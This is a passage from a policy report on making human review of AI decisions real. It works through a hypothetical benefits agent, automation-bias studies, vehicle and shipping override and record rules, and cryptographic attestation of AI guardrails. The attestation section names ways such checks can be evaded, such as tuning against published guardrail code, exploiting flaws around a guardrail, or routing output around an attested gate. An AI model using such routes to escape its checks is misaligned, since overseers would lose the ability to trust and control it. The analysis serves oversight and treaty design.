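**Fewer and better-chosen cases.** With the filter that flags 280 refusals, the reviewer would have to raise her catch rate from 60 to at least 67 per cent to leave tenants no worse off. Giving her fewer cases does not guarantee that increase. In Yan's experiment, one group had a model that handled 8 of the 18 actions and sent them the other 10, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 54 per cent of the seven, compared with 60 per cent among people who reviewed all 18 actions.

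A third group wrote rules in advance and did worse still, about 20 percentage points below those who approved each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups felt that they had a lot of control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of how well she is doing.

A filter helps mainly by giving the reviewer more time for each letter, but only if the office keeps its 167 hours of review. She then has about 36 minutes for each of the 280 letters, nearly enough to decide the claim from scratch. If the office cuts her hours in proportion to the number of letters, she still has only five minutes for each.

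A caseworker who decides a claim before seeing the agent's answer has her own view to compare it with. But deciding all 2,000 claims by hand, at 40 minutes each, would take 11 caseworkers. It would be quicker for her to enter just three months of earnings before the software reveals the agent's figure. For the tenant with irregular earnings, the screen would then show €1,300 next to €2,100.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists countering mental shortcuts as a possible remedy for automation bias, and this would be one way to do it. The experiments described here did not test this method. The software should compare the two figures itself and ask for a reason when they differ, because people do not always stick to an earlier judgment. In Yan's study, the agent's final actions departed from participants' stated preferences about a quarter of the time.

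If two caseworkers each caught 60 per cent of errors and their mistakes were independent, only 16 of 100 wrong refusals would get past both, but they may share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors that the first caseworker misses involve a rule neither of them understands. The second would catch about six of the other ten, so 34 would still go out. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is. The second caseworker should therefore not see the agent's draft or the first signature until she has entered her own figures.

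In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave six invented cases and optional advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent, while those given sound advice scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

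A large effect remained after the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. The benefits office might do better to train caseworkers on the specific rules its agent gets wrong, then use planted cases to test whether they catch more errors.

**Making rejection as easy as approval.** If signing a letter takes one click and rejecting it means writing a page of reasons, a tired reviewer has a motive to sign. The experiment on emissions figures suggests that even a small extra task can have this effect. The office could let her return a doubtful letter with one click and have a colleague recalculate the claim. It should also check the letters she returns, because easier rejection may lead to more mistaken overrides.

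Publishing override rates would let tenants' groups notice if an office almost never disagreed with its agent. But a manager who wanted a respectable rate could encourage caseworkers to reject a few more letters, whether or not the letters contained errors. The office should therefore also publish the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch and the share of overrides that turn out to be correct.

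### What else is human review for?

Many defenders of human review would accept most of this evidence and still want a person involved, even one who misses 40 errors a month when a filter would be more accurate. They argue that it offends a person's dignity to be refused help with the rent by a machine alone, even if the decision is correct. An official can also listen to circumstances that no form covers, show mercy where the law allows it, and be called to explain the decision in court.

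These are good reasons to involve a person, but they only weakly support the kind of review that most approval gates provide. A caseworker who spends five minutes on a draft never speaks to the tenant, so the tenant has not been heard. If she signs almost everything, the decision is hardly hers, just as the decision in the SCHUFA case was not the bank's own. Her name on the letter gives a court somebody to question. But the EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, and a reviewer with too little time is easy to blame.

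Contacting the tenant before the refusal takes effect would better protect her dignity and her chance to be heard. A 15-minute call for each of the 2,000 refusals would take 500 hours a month, or the work of about four caseworkers. The call could also catch errors that a reviewer misses, because the tenant knows things that are not in the file. A letter that states the income figure and gives her a week to object would take less staff time. Even if she knows nothing about the averaging rule, she would know that she does not usually earn €2,100 a month.

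## How have transport treaties fared with override rules and compulsory records?

The Convention is not yet in force, so nobody has enforced it. For decades, treaties on roads, ships and aircraft have required a person in control, a record, or both, and they show how well such rules work when people have reasons to avoid them.

### A driver in control

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* status page. Its original rule in Article 8, reproduced in Oman's accession decree (Qanoon.om, *مرسوم سلطاني رقم ٢٠ / ٢٠٢٠*, 2020), requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle".

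That wording became awkward once cars could steer and brake by themselves. In 2014 Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment, which took effect in 2016. Its text, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, requires that the driver be able to override a driving system or switch it off, unless the system meets the international technical rules for vehicles.

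A later amendment, Article 34bis, went further. It treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on its operation, according to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). The article does not mention override. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*.

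The permission does not give a car that may lawfully drive itself in one country the right to do so in another. National law can also add a step. In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a national list of self-driving vehicles alongside the international approval.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

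The most detailed override rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's input. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but cars that can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place may now go up to 130 km/h.

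When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. The signal must grow more urgent within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and stops. It can begin this manoeuvre at once if there is a severe fault. The driver must then restart the engine before using the system again, so this is a latched fallback like the one the benefits office needs.

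At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. If it held its speed throughout the warning, it would have to drive safely for about half a kilometre without the driver's help. The rule gives the driver a chance to take over but does not rely on it.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Article 14 of the AI Act has no comparable test for a caseworker, and a sign such as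 blinking would show only that the caseworker was awake.

According to the Regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules limit this. Turning the wheel overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, which depend partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. The car may also weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. This exception is narrow, and it is sensible when a driver wakes with a start and grabs the wheel. The car must record each use of it.

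### The car's recorder

Every car with this system must carry a data recorder. The recorder has to store, among other things:

- each time the system switches on or off, and whether the driver did it with the button, the wheel or a pedal
- each transition demand and its cause
- each emergency manoeuvre, minimum risk manoeuvre and detected collision
- each severe failure
- each time the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input.

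Each entry must include the date, the time to within one second, and a way to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, and the recorder must resist tampering. The system may not switch on unless the recorder is working.

The recorder is meant to show how the system and the driver interacted, so its data can usually settle which of them was driving. It does not have to store what the cameras captured or why the software braked. A tenant contesting a refusal would need a more detailed record.

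Old entries also disappear, because the newest entry replaces the oldest when the memory is full. The Regulation sets no minimum capacity, but according to a footnote, experts were considering 2,500 time-stamped entries, or about six months of use. A driver accused of speeding a year earlier might find no record left.

### Approval before sale

A manufacturer must submit documents and a sample vehicle to a national approval authority and cannot certify its own system. The authority's technical service examines the design and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the car passes, the authority approves the whole vehicle type and notifies the other countries that apply the Regulation. Those countries generally have to accept the approval, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to obtain it. The authority can later inspect the factory, normally every two years, and can withdraw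 the approval if the cars no longer match the approved type.

The manufacturer must report every modification, including software updates, to the authority, which decides whether the change needs only new paperwork, further tests or a fresh approval.

Approval can still fail badly. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars, which had passed their official tests, contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Regulation No. 157 makes similar cheating harder by adding road tests and an audit of the design, but it still depends heavily on what the manufacturer discloses.

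### From fixed limits to an argued case

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving that also cover cars with no driver's controls. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions. One is a UN Regulation for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and it binds the countries that apply it. The other is a template that a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, can each decide whether to adopt.

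The binding version was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 and gave them six months to object. The draft fails only if more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

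Nobody on board can override a car without a steering wheel, so the new rules have to make it safe by other means. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, showing that the system drives at least as well as a competent and careful person. An authority or a designated assessor reviews it. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in use and report serious incidents.

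According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on these methods than on strict tests with pass marks. Regulation No. 157 could set exact times and distances because it covered one task on one kind of road. General driving involves too many situations for that. Even definitions were difficult to settle. In May, experts were still discussing whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

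A safety case is closer to what a benefits agent would need, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgment and has little track record so far. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### The oil record book

Shipping has a much longer record of enforcement and cheating. Water that collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room mixes with leaking oil. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, lets a ship pump this water into the sea only if the water has passed through an approved filter and contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. On larger ships, the filter must have an alarm and automatically stop the discharge if the oil content exceeds that limit.

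MARPOL also requires an oil record book on every ship of 400 gross tonnage or more and every tanker of 150 gross tonnage or more. The officer in charge signs each entry, the master signs each completed page, and the ship keeps the book for three years after the last entry. Officials in any member state's port may inspect the book and take a copy that courts can use as evidence.

Filters are slow and need maintenance, and ports charge to take the waste. Some crews therefore bolt on a bypass, known as a "magic pipe", that carries oily water around the filter and overboard. They remove the pipe before reaching port and write in the record book that the water went through the filter.

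Inspectors look for scratched paint on pipe joints and for oil inside pipes that should have carried only clean water. They also compare the book with other records. Suppose a ship burns 1,200 tonnes of heavy fuel in a month, which should produce about 12 tonnes of oily sludge, or 1 per cent of the fuel. If the book shows that the crew burned four tonnes of sludge and landed three, and the tank holds two, three tonnes are missing. Reports from crew members work better than either method, and US law encourages them by allowing courts to give informants up to half of certain fines.

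### The *Caribbean Princess*

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* found that colleagues had used a magic pipe off the coast of England. He left the ship at Southampton and reported it to the British authorities, who passed his evidence to the US Coast Guard. Coast Guard officers examined the ship when it reached New York in September. By then the pipe was gone, and some of the crew lied to the officers.

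According to the US Department of Justice, the crew pumped out about 4,227 gallons (16,000 litres) of oily waste in that one discharge while running clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment to create a digital record of a lawful discharge. Tamper-evident logging would only have preserved the false reading. The ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005, so eight years of port calls had not stopped them.

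Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty to seven felonies and accepted a $40 million penalty, then the largest ever for deliberate pollution by ships. The court awarded the engineer $1 million and put the company on probation for five years, with outside audits of ships across its parent company, Carnival. In 2019 Princess and Carnival admitted violating that probation, partly by sending teams to prepare ships before the auditors arrived, and paid another $20 million.

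### Why prosecutors charge the book

The discharge took place 23 miles off England, outside American waters. Under MARPOL, a discharge on the high seas is mainly a matter for the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, which may have little interest in prosecuting. But bringing a foreign ship into an American port with a false record book is an offence there. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the duty to maintain an accurate book applies in port even if the crew made the false entries at sea.

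A false record book is also easier to prove than an illegal discharge. The prosecutor has to show that an entry was untrue and that the crew knew it, but doesn't have to find the oil or show where it went. A crew that breaks the discharge limit must either record the offence or commit a second one by hiding it.

An AI law could use the same approach. If a caseworker records that she checked a tenant's payslips, but the document store shows that nobody opened them, an inspector could prove the record false without deciding whether the refusal was wrong. This would expose sham reviews but not honest mistakes.

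### Ships without crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory instrument that sets safety goals, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, so it does not oblige any state to require human override.

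During the drafting of the IMO's code for autonomous ships, a working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The advanced draft analysed in the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* defines autonomous ships as ones designed to operate without human assistance or interaction. The two are compatible if the master supervises from shore and intervenes only when something goes wrong, but the master would then need a reliable link to the ship and enough warning to intervene.

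States will have time to find out whether this works. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to gather experience before adopting a mandatory code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

### Records that are not for blame

Technical annexes to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, require large aircraft to carry flight recorders and set out how states should investigate accidents. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. States should keep cockpit voice recordings out of those proceedings unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

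The separation makes pilots more willing to accept a microphone in the cockpit and to admit mistakes. If an investigator learns that a crew misread a display, the manufacturer can change that display on every aircraft of that type. However, bereaved families may not get to use the best evidence, and pilots can't fully rely on the protection because it is not absolute.

The benefits office could not seal its whole log this way, because a tenant needs her own entry to appeal. But it could protect a caseworker who reports that she signed several refusals without noticing the averaging mistake. The office would then learn about a fault that she might otherwise hide.

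### How far the comparison goes

The car and ship rules share several features that a benefits agent mostly lacks.

| Feature | Cars under Regulation No. 157 | Ships under MARPOL | The benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty someone can measure | At least ten seconds' warning before an ordinary automatic stop | No more than 15 parts of oil per million | A signature on every refusal, but not a fair decision |
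| A shared technical standard | One regulation for 57 parties | Common specifications for filters and meters | European standards still in draft at the end of 2025 |
| Approval before use | A national authority tests the type | The flag state or its agent surveys the ship and issues a certificate | Under the AI Act, the provider assesses its own system |
| Outside inspection | The approval authority checks production | Officials in foreign ports can board | National regulators only |

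The *Caribbean Princess* polluted for eight years despite these features. They did make the offence clear once somebody reported it, because everyone already agreed on the limit and on what the record book had to contain. Nobody knows how many ships still cheat, so the prosecutions are better evidence that the rules can be enforced than that most crews obey them.

Regulation No. 157 offers part of a solution to the problem of frequent AI updates. A supplier could report each change to a regulator, and the log could identify the version behind each refusal. Sorting minor changes from major ones is harder, because a one-line change to an agent's instructions might alter how it treats irregular earnings, while a much larger change might have no effect on refusals. The regulator would probably need to run the same test cases after every update and keep some of them secret so that nobody could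 tune the agent to pass.

AI's many possible uses are easier to regulate if each approval covers a particular use rather than a whole model. Approval under Regulation No. 157, for example, does not allow a car to drive itself everywhere. A regulator could likewise approve an agent to draft housing-benefit decisions and require a new assessment before a benefits office used it to investigate fraud.

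The transport treaty model is hardest to apply to rights. Once negotiators had decided how much oil was acceptable, an engineer could build a meter, but no instrument measures whether a refusal respected a tenant's rights. Treaty partners could agree on numbers for narrower things, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. But an office could meet every target and still treat a tenant unlawfully. Such a gap between the target and the duty is much less likely with a limit on oil in water.

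The transport treaties also give states leverage, because they can detain a ship in port or refuse to let a car on the market. A city's AI benefits agent does not enter other countries as a ship does, so treaty partners have no similar opportunity to demand its records. They have more influence over the supplier if it wants to sell the same agent in their countries.

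## How could treaty partners check that a state's controls are real?

Under the Convention, partner governments will depend mostly on what each state reports about itself, because no foreign official has a right to enter a city's benefits office and read its audit log. Port inspectors, by contrast, can board a foreign ship and check its oil record book.

### What the Convention provides

The treaty text that the Council of Europe (2024) published has four articles on checking and disputes:

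- **Article 23** creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It can identify problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty.
- **Article 24** requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that.
- **Article 26** requires each Party to have at least one independent domestic body that oversees compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs.
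- **Article 29** tells Parties to settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

The Conference's recommendations are not binding, but Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Under the same report, the Parties to a dispute choose the procedure for settling it, so a state accused of running sham reviews could refuse arbitration. A Party can also assign oversight to an existing authority, or even to a unit inside a government body if that unit is independent enough.

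A state bound by the treaty from April 2027 could wait until spring 2029 to submit its first report, and by then the benefits agent would have drafted another 2,400 wrong refusals. The report must cover public bodies, their contractors and the private sector, but not activities the state has exempted on national security grounds.

The Convention has no inspectors, court or sanctions of its own. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously breaching the organisation's founding principles, but it can't do this to a state that only breaks the AI treaty. Any Party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

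### The critics and the reply

Some of these gaps were visible before governments adopted the text. In April 2024, Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, reviewed the draft for the Assembly's legal affairs committee. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) says she would have preferred to give the Conference an explicit power to monitor how states carry out the treaty, but thought its other powers provided enough of a legal basis. The committee's draft opinion also proposed giving national oversight bodies powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final Article 26 mentions only "necessary powers".

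The committee also proposed adding the words "human review" to Article 15. Earlier public drafts had referred to human review or oversight, but negotiators had removed the reference, and the final article leaves it out. With those words, a partner government could have asked a state to show who reviews its benefits refusals. Under the final text, the state can answer that it protects tenants in some other way.

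ENSURED expects the exemptions for national security and much of the private sector to limit the treaty's effect. It also points out that small states may lack the money for a capable oversight body, while larger ones may do only the minimum. The first states to ratify will write the Conference's rules and set the example for how much to disclose. Detailed disclosure could be one of the treaty's most useful results, but it could also discourage other governments from joining.

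Defenders reply that a framework treaty is only meant to be a start. Ævarsdóttir expects further instruments for areas such as policing, health care and migration. She quotes Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, who credits similar committees with turning the organisation's cybercrime and data protection treaties into global benchmarks. But strong checks may be difficult to add later. An amendment takes effect only when every Party has accepted it, so one reluctant state could block a duty to admit inspectors. The Council of Europe commentary suggests using a protocol for major changes.

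Defenders can also point to existing human rights courts. A tenant in Norway who had lost in the national courts could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and another state could also bring a case there. The judges would apply the European Convention on Human Rights, but according to ENSURED, they may use the AI treaty to help interpret it. This is a fairly good answer for Europe, but it does little for a tenant in Canada or Japan. Even in Europe, a judgment may come years after the eviction.

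The Conference decides the format of national reports, so it could, without amending the treaty, ask each Party for the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch, or the number of benefits systems that keep a log. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a determined objector could delay such a request. The EU, as the first to ratify, would be well placed to press for these figures.

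### How attestation works

A state could offer its partners technical evidence as well as a written report. Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a stated piece of software ran on stated hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to prove that an AI agent's guardrail had run. A guardrail is software that checks what an agent receives, does or produces, so the benefits office's approval gate is one example. The office could apply the method like this:

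1. It loads the gate's program into a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else.
2. As the program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The office then loads its AI agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the supplier can keep the agent's instructions secret.
4. When the agent drafts a letter, the gate checks it and computes a hash of the case file and the letter together.
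5. The environment signs a document containing the measurement and the second hash. The office has no access to the signing key.
6. An outsider checks that the signature traces back to the hardware or cloud company, that the measurement matches the gate's published code, and that the second hash matches the file and letter.

If f is the gate's program, x the case file, r the letter and H a hash function, the signed document is

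σ = Sign(m, d), where m = H(f) and d = H(x, r)

Changing one line of the gate changes m, and changing one word of the letter changes d. The office can also leave x out of the second hash, so that a tenant could check the proof with only the letter she received.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the check caught every change. This confirms that the software works as designed, but a more skilled attacker would try something less obvious.

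The protected environment made the agent and its guardrails between 25 and 38 per cent slower. Producing a proof took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but this was still only about $140 a month, compared with $8. A city that pays several caseworkers to check refusals could easily afford it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

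A valid proof shows that this gate checked this letter, but not that the gate was effective. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. One guardrail in their experiment, a filter for harmful content, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and the system could have issued a valid proof for each one the filter missed.

In the benefits office, likewise, every wrong refusal that the reviewer missed would go out with a valid proof.

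Publishing the guardrail's code creates another weakness, because a dishonest developer can study it and practise until harmful output gets through. The agent might also bypass the guardrail by exploiting a flaw in the surrounding program. Jin and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code, into the protected environment after the measurement.

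Attestation also doesn't prove that the office uses no other system. The office could send some letters through the attested gate, show the proofs for those letters to a foreign inspector, and send the rest from an ordinary server. Requiring a proof on every refusal letter would partly solve this. A tenant whose letter had no proof would then have evidence of a breach, if she or her lawyer knew to look for one.

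Governments would also have to agree on whose signature to trust. In the experiment, everyone had to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the key. A company's customers may accept that, but a government might suspect that a rival state could force a cloud company on its territory to sign something false. If each state used only domestic hardware, it would in effect be certifying itself. Requiring signatures from two manufacturers in different countries would help, but it would make the system more complicated.

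### What is feasible now, and against whom?

Three studies from 2026 sort proposed technical checks by how practical they are. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models at inference, when people are using them. Fifteen build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself.

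That is a serious problem for a treaty, because partners are examining the state itself. How much it matters depends on why controls fail. A city benefits office, for example, is more likely to have never switched on its log than to have had experts forge it. Existing tools could reveal that kind of neglect, but partners should be much less confident in those tools when they have reason to think a government is trying to deceive them.

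The ratings depend partly on judgment. A second assessor rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on a four-step scale on the other two. A mechanism that companies already sell may still be too weak for a regulator to rely on.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same method to 20 controls on chips and data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI.

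| What partners want to check | Feasible now | Later or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 15 of 20 mechanisms have a commercial basis | Checks that hold against a highly capable state |
| What known chips are doing | Cloud billing records; rough estimates from power use; software that recognises AI training when the operator cooperates | Meters on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; limits built into hardware |
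| Where chips are | Tracking new chips from the factory; finding large data centres | Finding small, hidden sites |

The hardware study concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. These controls depend on chipmaking being concentrated in a few companies, and it may become less concentrated in the meantime.

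Ansari argues that hardware for treaty checks should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. The benefits office's log is also meant to make tampering evident.

### Why chips are easier to check than rights

Agreements that limit AI training or computing power concern physical objects. As Ansari explains, computing power is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and quantifiable because people can count chips and calculations.

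Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: ensuring that declared data centres obey the limit, ensuring that new chips go only to declared data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two technically solvable. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared site is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are easy to track because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors.

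Finding hidden chips is harder. Using public records and satellite images, the research group Epoch AI located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it searched only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, a treaty will have to cover sites that satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could be larger than the technical ones.

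Almost none of this helps partners check the controls on the benefits agent. If each case took one minute on a server, a month's 10,000 cases would keep one machine busy for 167 hours, less than a quarter of the month. No satellite could find that machine. Inspectors who did find it would learn little from its power use, because a wrong refusal takes about as much computing as a correct one. Two inspectors could also easily disagree about whether a caseworker's review was effective, whereas they should get the same number if they count the same chips.

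Rights duties do have the advantage of witnesses. Every tenant the office wrongly refuses gets a letter and has a reason to complain, whereas most people who know about a hidden data centre have reasons to keep quiet.

Treaty partners could check results instead of software. Suppose the national oversight body picks 500 of a month's refusal letters at random and recalculates each claim. It should find about 25 wrong refusals if nobody is really reviewing the agent's drafts, and about 10 if the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. At 40 minutes a claim, the check takes 333 hours, and it works whatever software the office uses.

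The oversight body could publish the result so that the Conference of the Parties can compare it with other countries' results. To stop the office from altering its log before the check, the body could also deposit the log's daily root with a regulator in another state, which would receive no personal data. But the body needs a legal right to open the files, so the investigative powers that Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed would have been useful. Without them, a government could set up an independent body that had to rely on the office's own figures.

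### A promise that nobody can check

Partners have the least to check when a promise concerns military AI, which the Convention does not cover. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on his spoken account and mentions no written text.

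Bessent's wording leaves even the scope of the promise unclear. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. But in the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", and of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first phrase would seem to require a person's involvement each time an AI system selects a target, while the last would let one general approve a campaign and leave the system to choose the targets.

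According to Udinmwen (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Even a precisely worded treaty would be very hard to verify. From the outside, a missile launch that an officer approved looks exactly like one that a machine made by itself. The records that would show the difference are among any military's most closely guarded secrets, and the officer may have approved the strike carelessly. Attestation could in principle prove that an approval gate ran, but each side would have to show the other its gate's code and trust the other's hardware, and neither could rule out that the other had a second system without a gate.

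The promise may still have some value. Officials in both countries can cite it when they write their own rules, and a government that openly abandoned it would damage its diplomatic standing somewhat. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Either country could use it to ask about a suspicious event, but would have to trust the other's answer.

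Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written promise that defined which decisions it covers would let each government accuse the other of a specific breach, even if the accuser could not prove it.

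## Who should answer when the controls worked and harm still followed?

The tenant whose earnings rose for a single month was wrongly refused benefits even though the controls worked. The benefits agent used her January figure of €2,100, although her three-month average of €1,300 was under the limit. The approval gate held the refusal letter, caseworker 14 opened the file and signed ten minutes later, and the log recorded every step.

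Suppose her appeal takes three months. In that time she misses €1,800 in benefit, loses her flat, and spends €2,400 on storage and a temporary room. A doctor diagnoses depression, and the treatment costs her €1,200. Her losses come to €5,400. The state, the city office, the supplier and the caseworker each played some part, and a different body of law applies to each.

### The state answers for its offices

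The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for a breach of international law in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. They are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Three of the rules on attribution could matter for a benefits agent:

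- **State organs (Article 4).** What an organ of the state does counts as the state's own conduct, whether the organ belongs to central government or to a city.
- **Bodies exercising public authority (Article 5).** A private company's conduct counts if the law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. A contractor with the legal power to decide benefit claims would be an example.
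- **Private actors under state direction (Article 8).** A private person's conduct counts if the state instructs, directs or controls it. The International Court of Justice set a high bar in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), where funding and training a rebel force did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did.

The tenant's case falls under Article 4 because a city office sent the refusal. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct is attributable to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so this would include the conduct of a caseworker who ignored the office's rules. The supplier's programming mistake is probably not attributable to the state, but this makes no difference because the conduct that harmed the tenant was the refusal.

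If the city had removed the caseworker and let the agent send letters by itself, a government would have only a weak argument that no organ had acted. The 2001 Articles refer to persons and entities and do not mention software, but the office chose the agent, connected it to the mail server and put its own name on the letter. Tax authorities have similarly sent computer-generated bills for decades.

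Attributing the refusal to the state does not prove a breach, because the tenant would still have to show that the refusal violated one of her rights. Whether good precautions excuse the state depends on whether it had to guarantee her a result or only take reasonable steps.

### Why buying a system does not transfer the duty

A state cannot excuse a breach by showing that its city bought a certified product from a reputable company. Under Articles 3 and 32, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law, and a purchase contract made under that law is no better an excuse. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, when it held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. The Court still found no violation,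 because it did not consider the boy's punishment severe enough.

The contract can determine who ultimately pays. If it includes an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to repay certain losses, the city can compensate the tenant and then recover the money from the supplier. But the tenant is not a party to that contract, and the city still owes her a remedy if the supplier goes bankrupt.

### What Article 9 adds

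The 2001 Articles establish that the state is responsible, but not which people or companies must answer to the tenant under national law. Article 9 of the Convention requires each Party to have a way to decide this. The Council of Europe commentary says those responsible for an AI system should be "answerable" for its adverse impacts, and lists civil, criminal and administrative liability among the possible means. For public bodies, it also mentions procedures for contesting decisions and specific duties for operators.

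Besides making decisions traceable, Parties must act before any harm occurs to ensure that those responsible for an AI system consider its risks to human rights.

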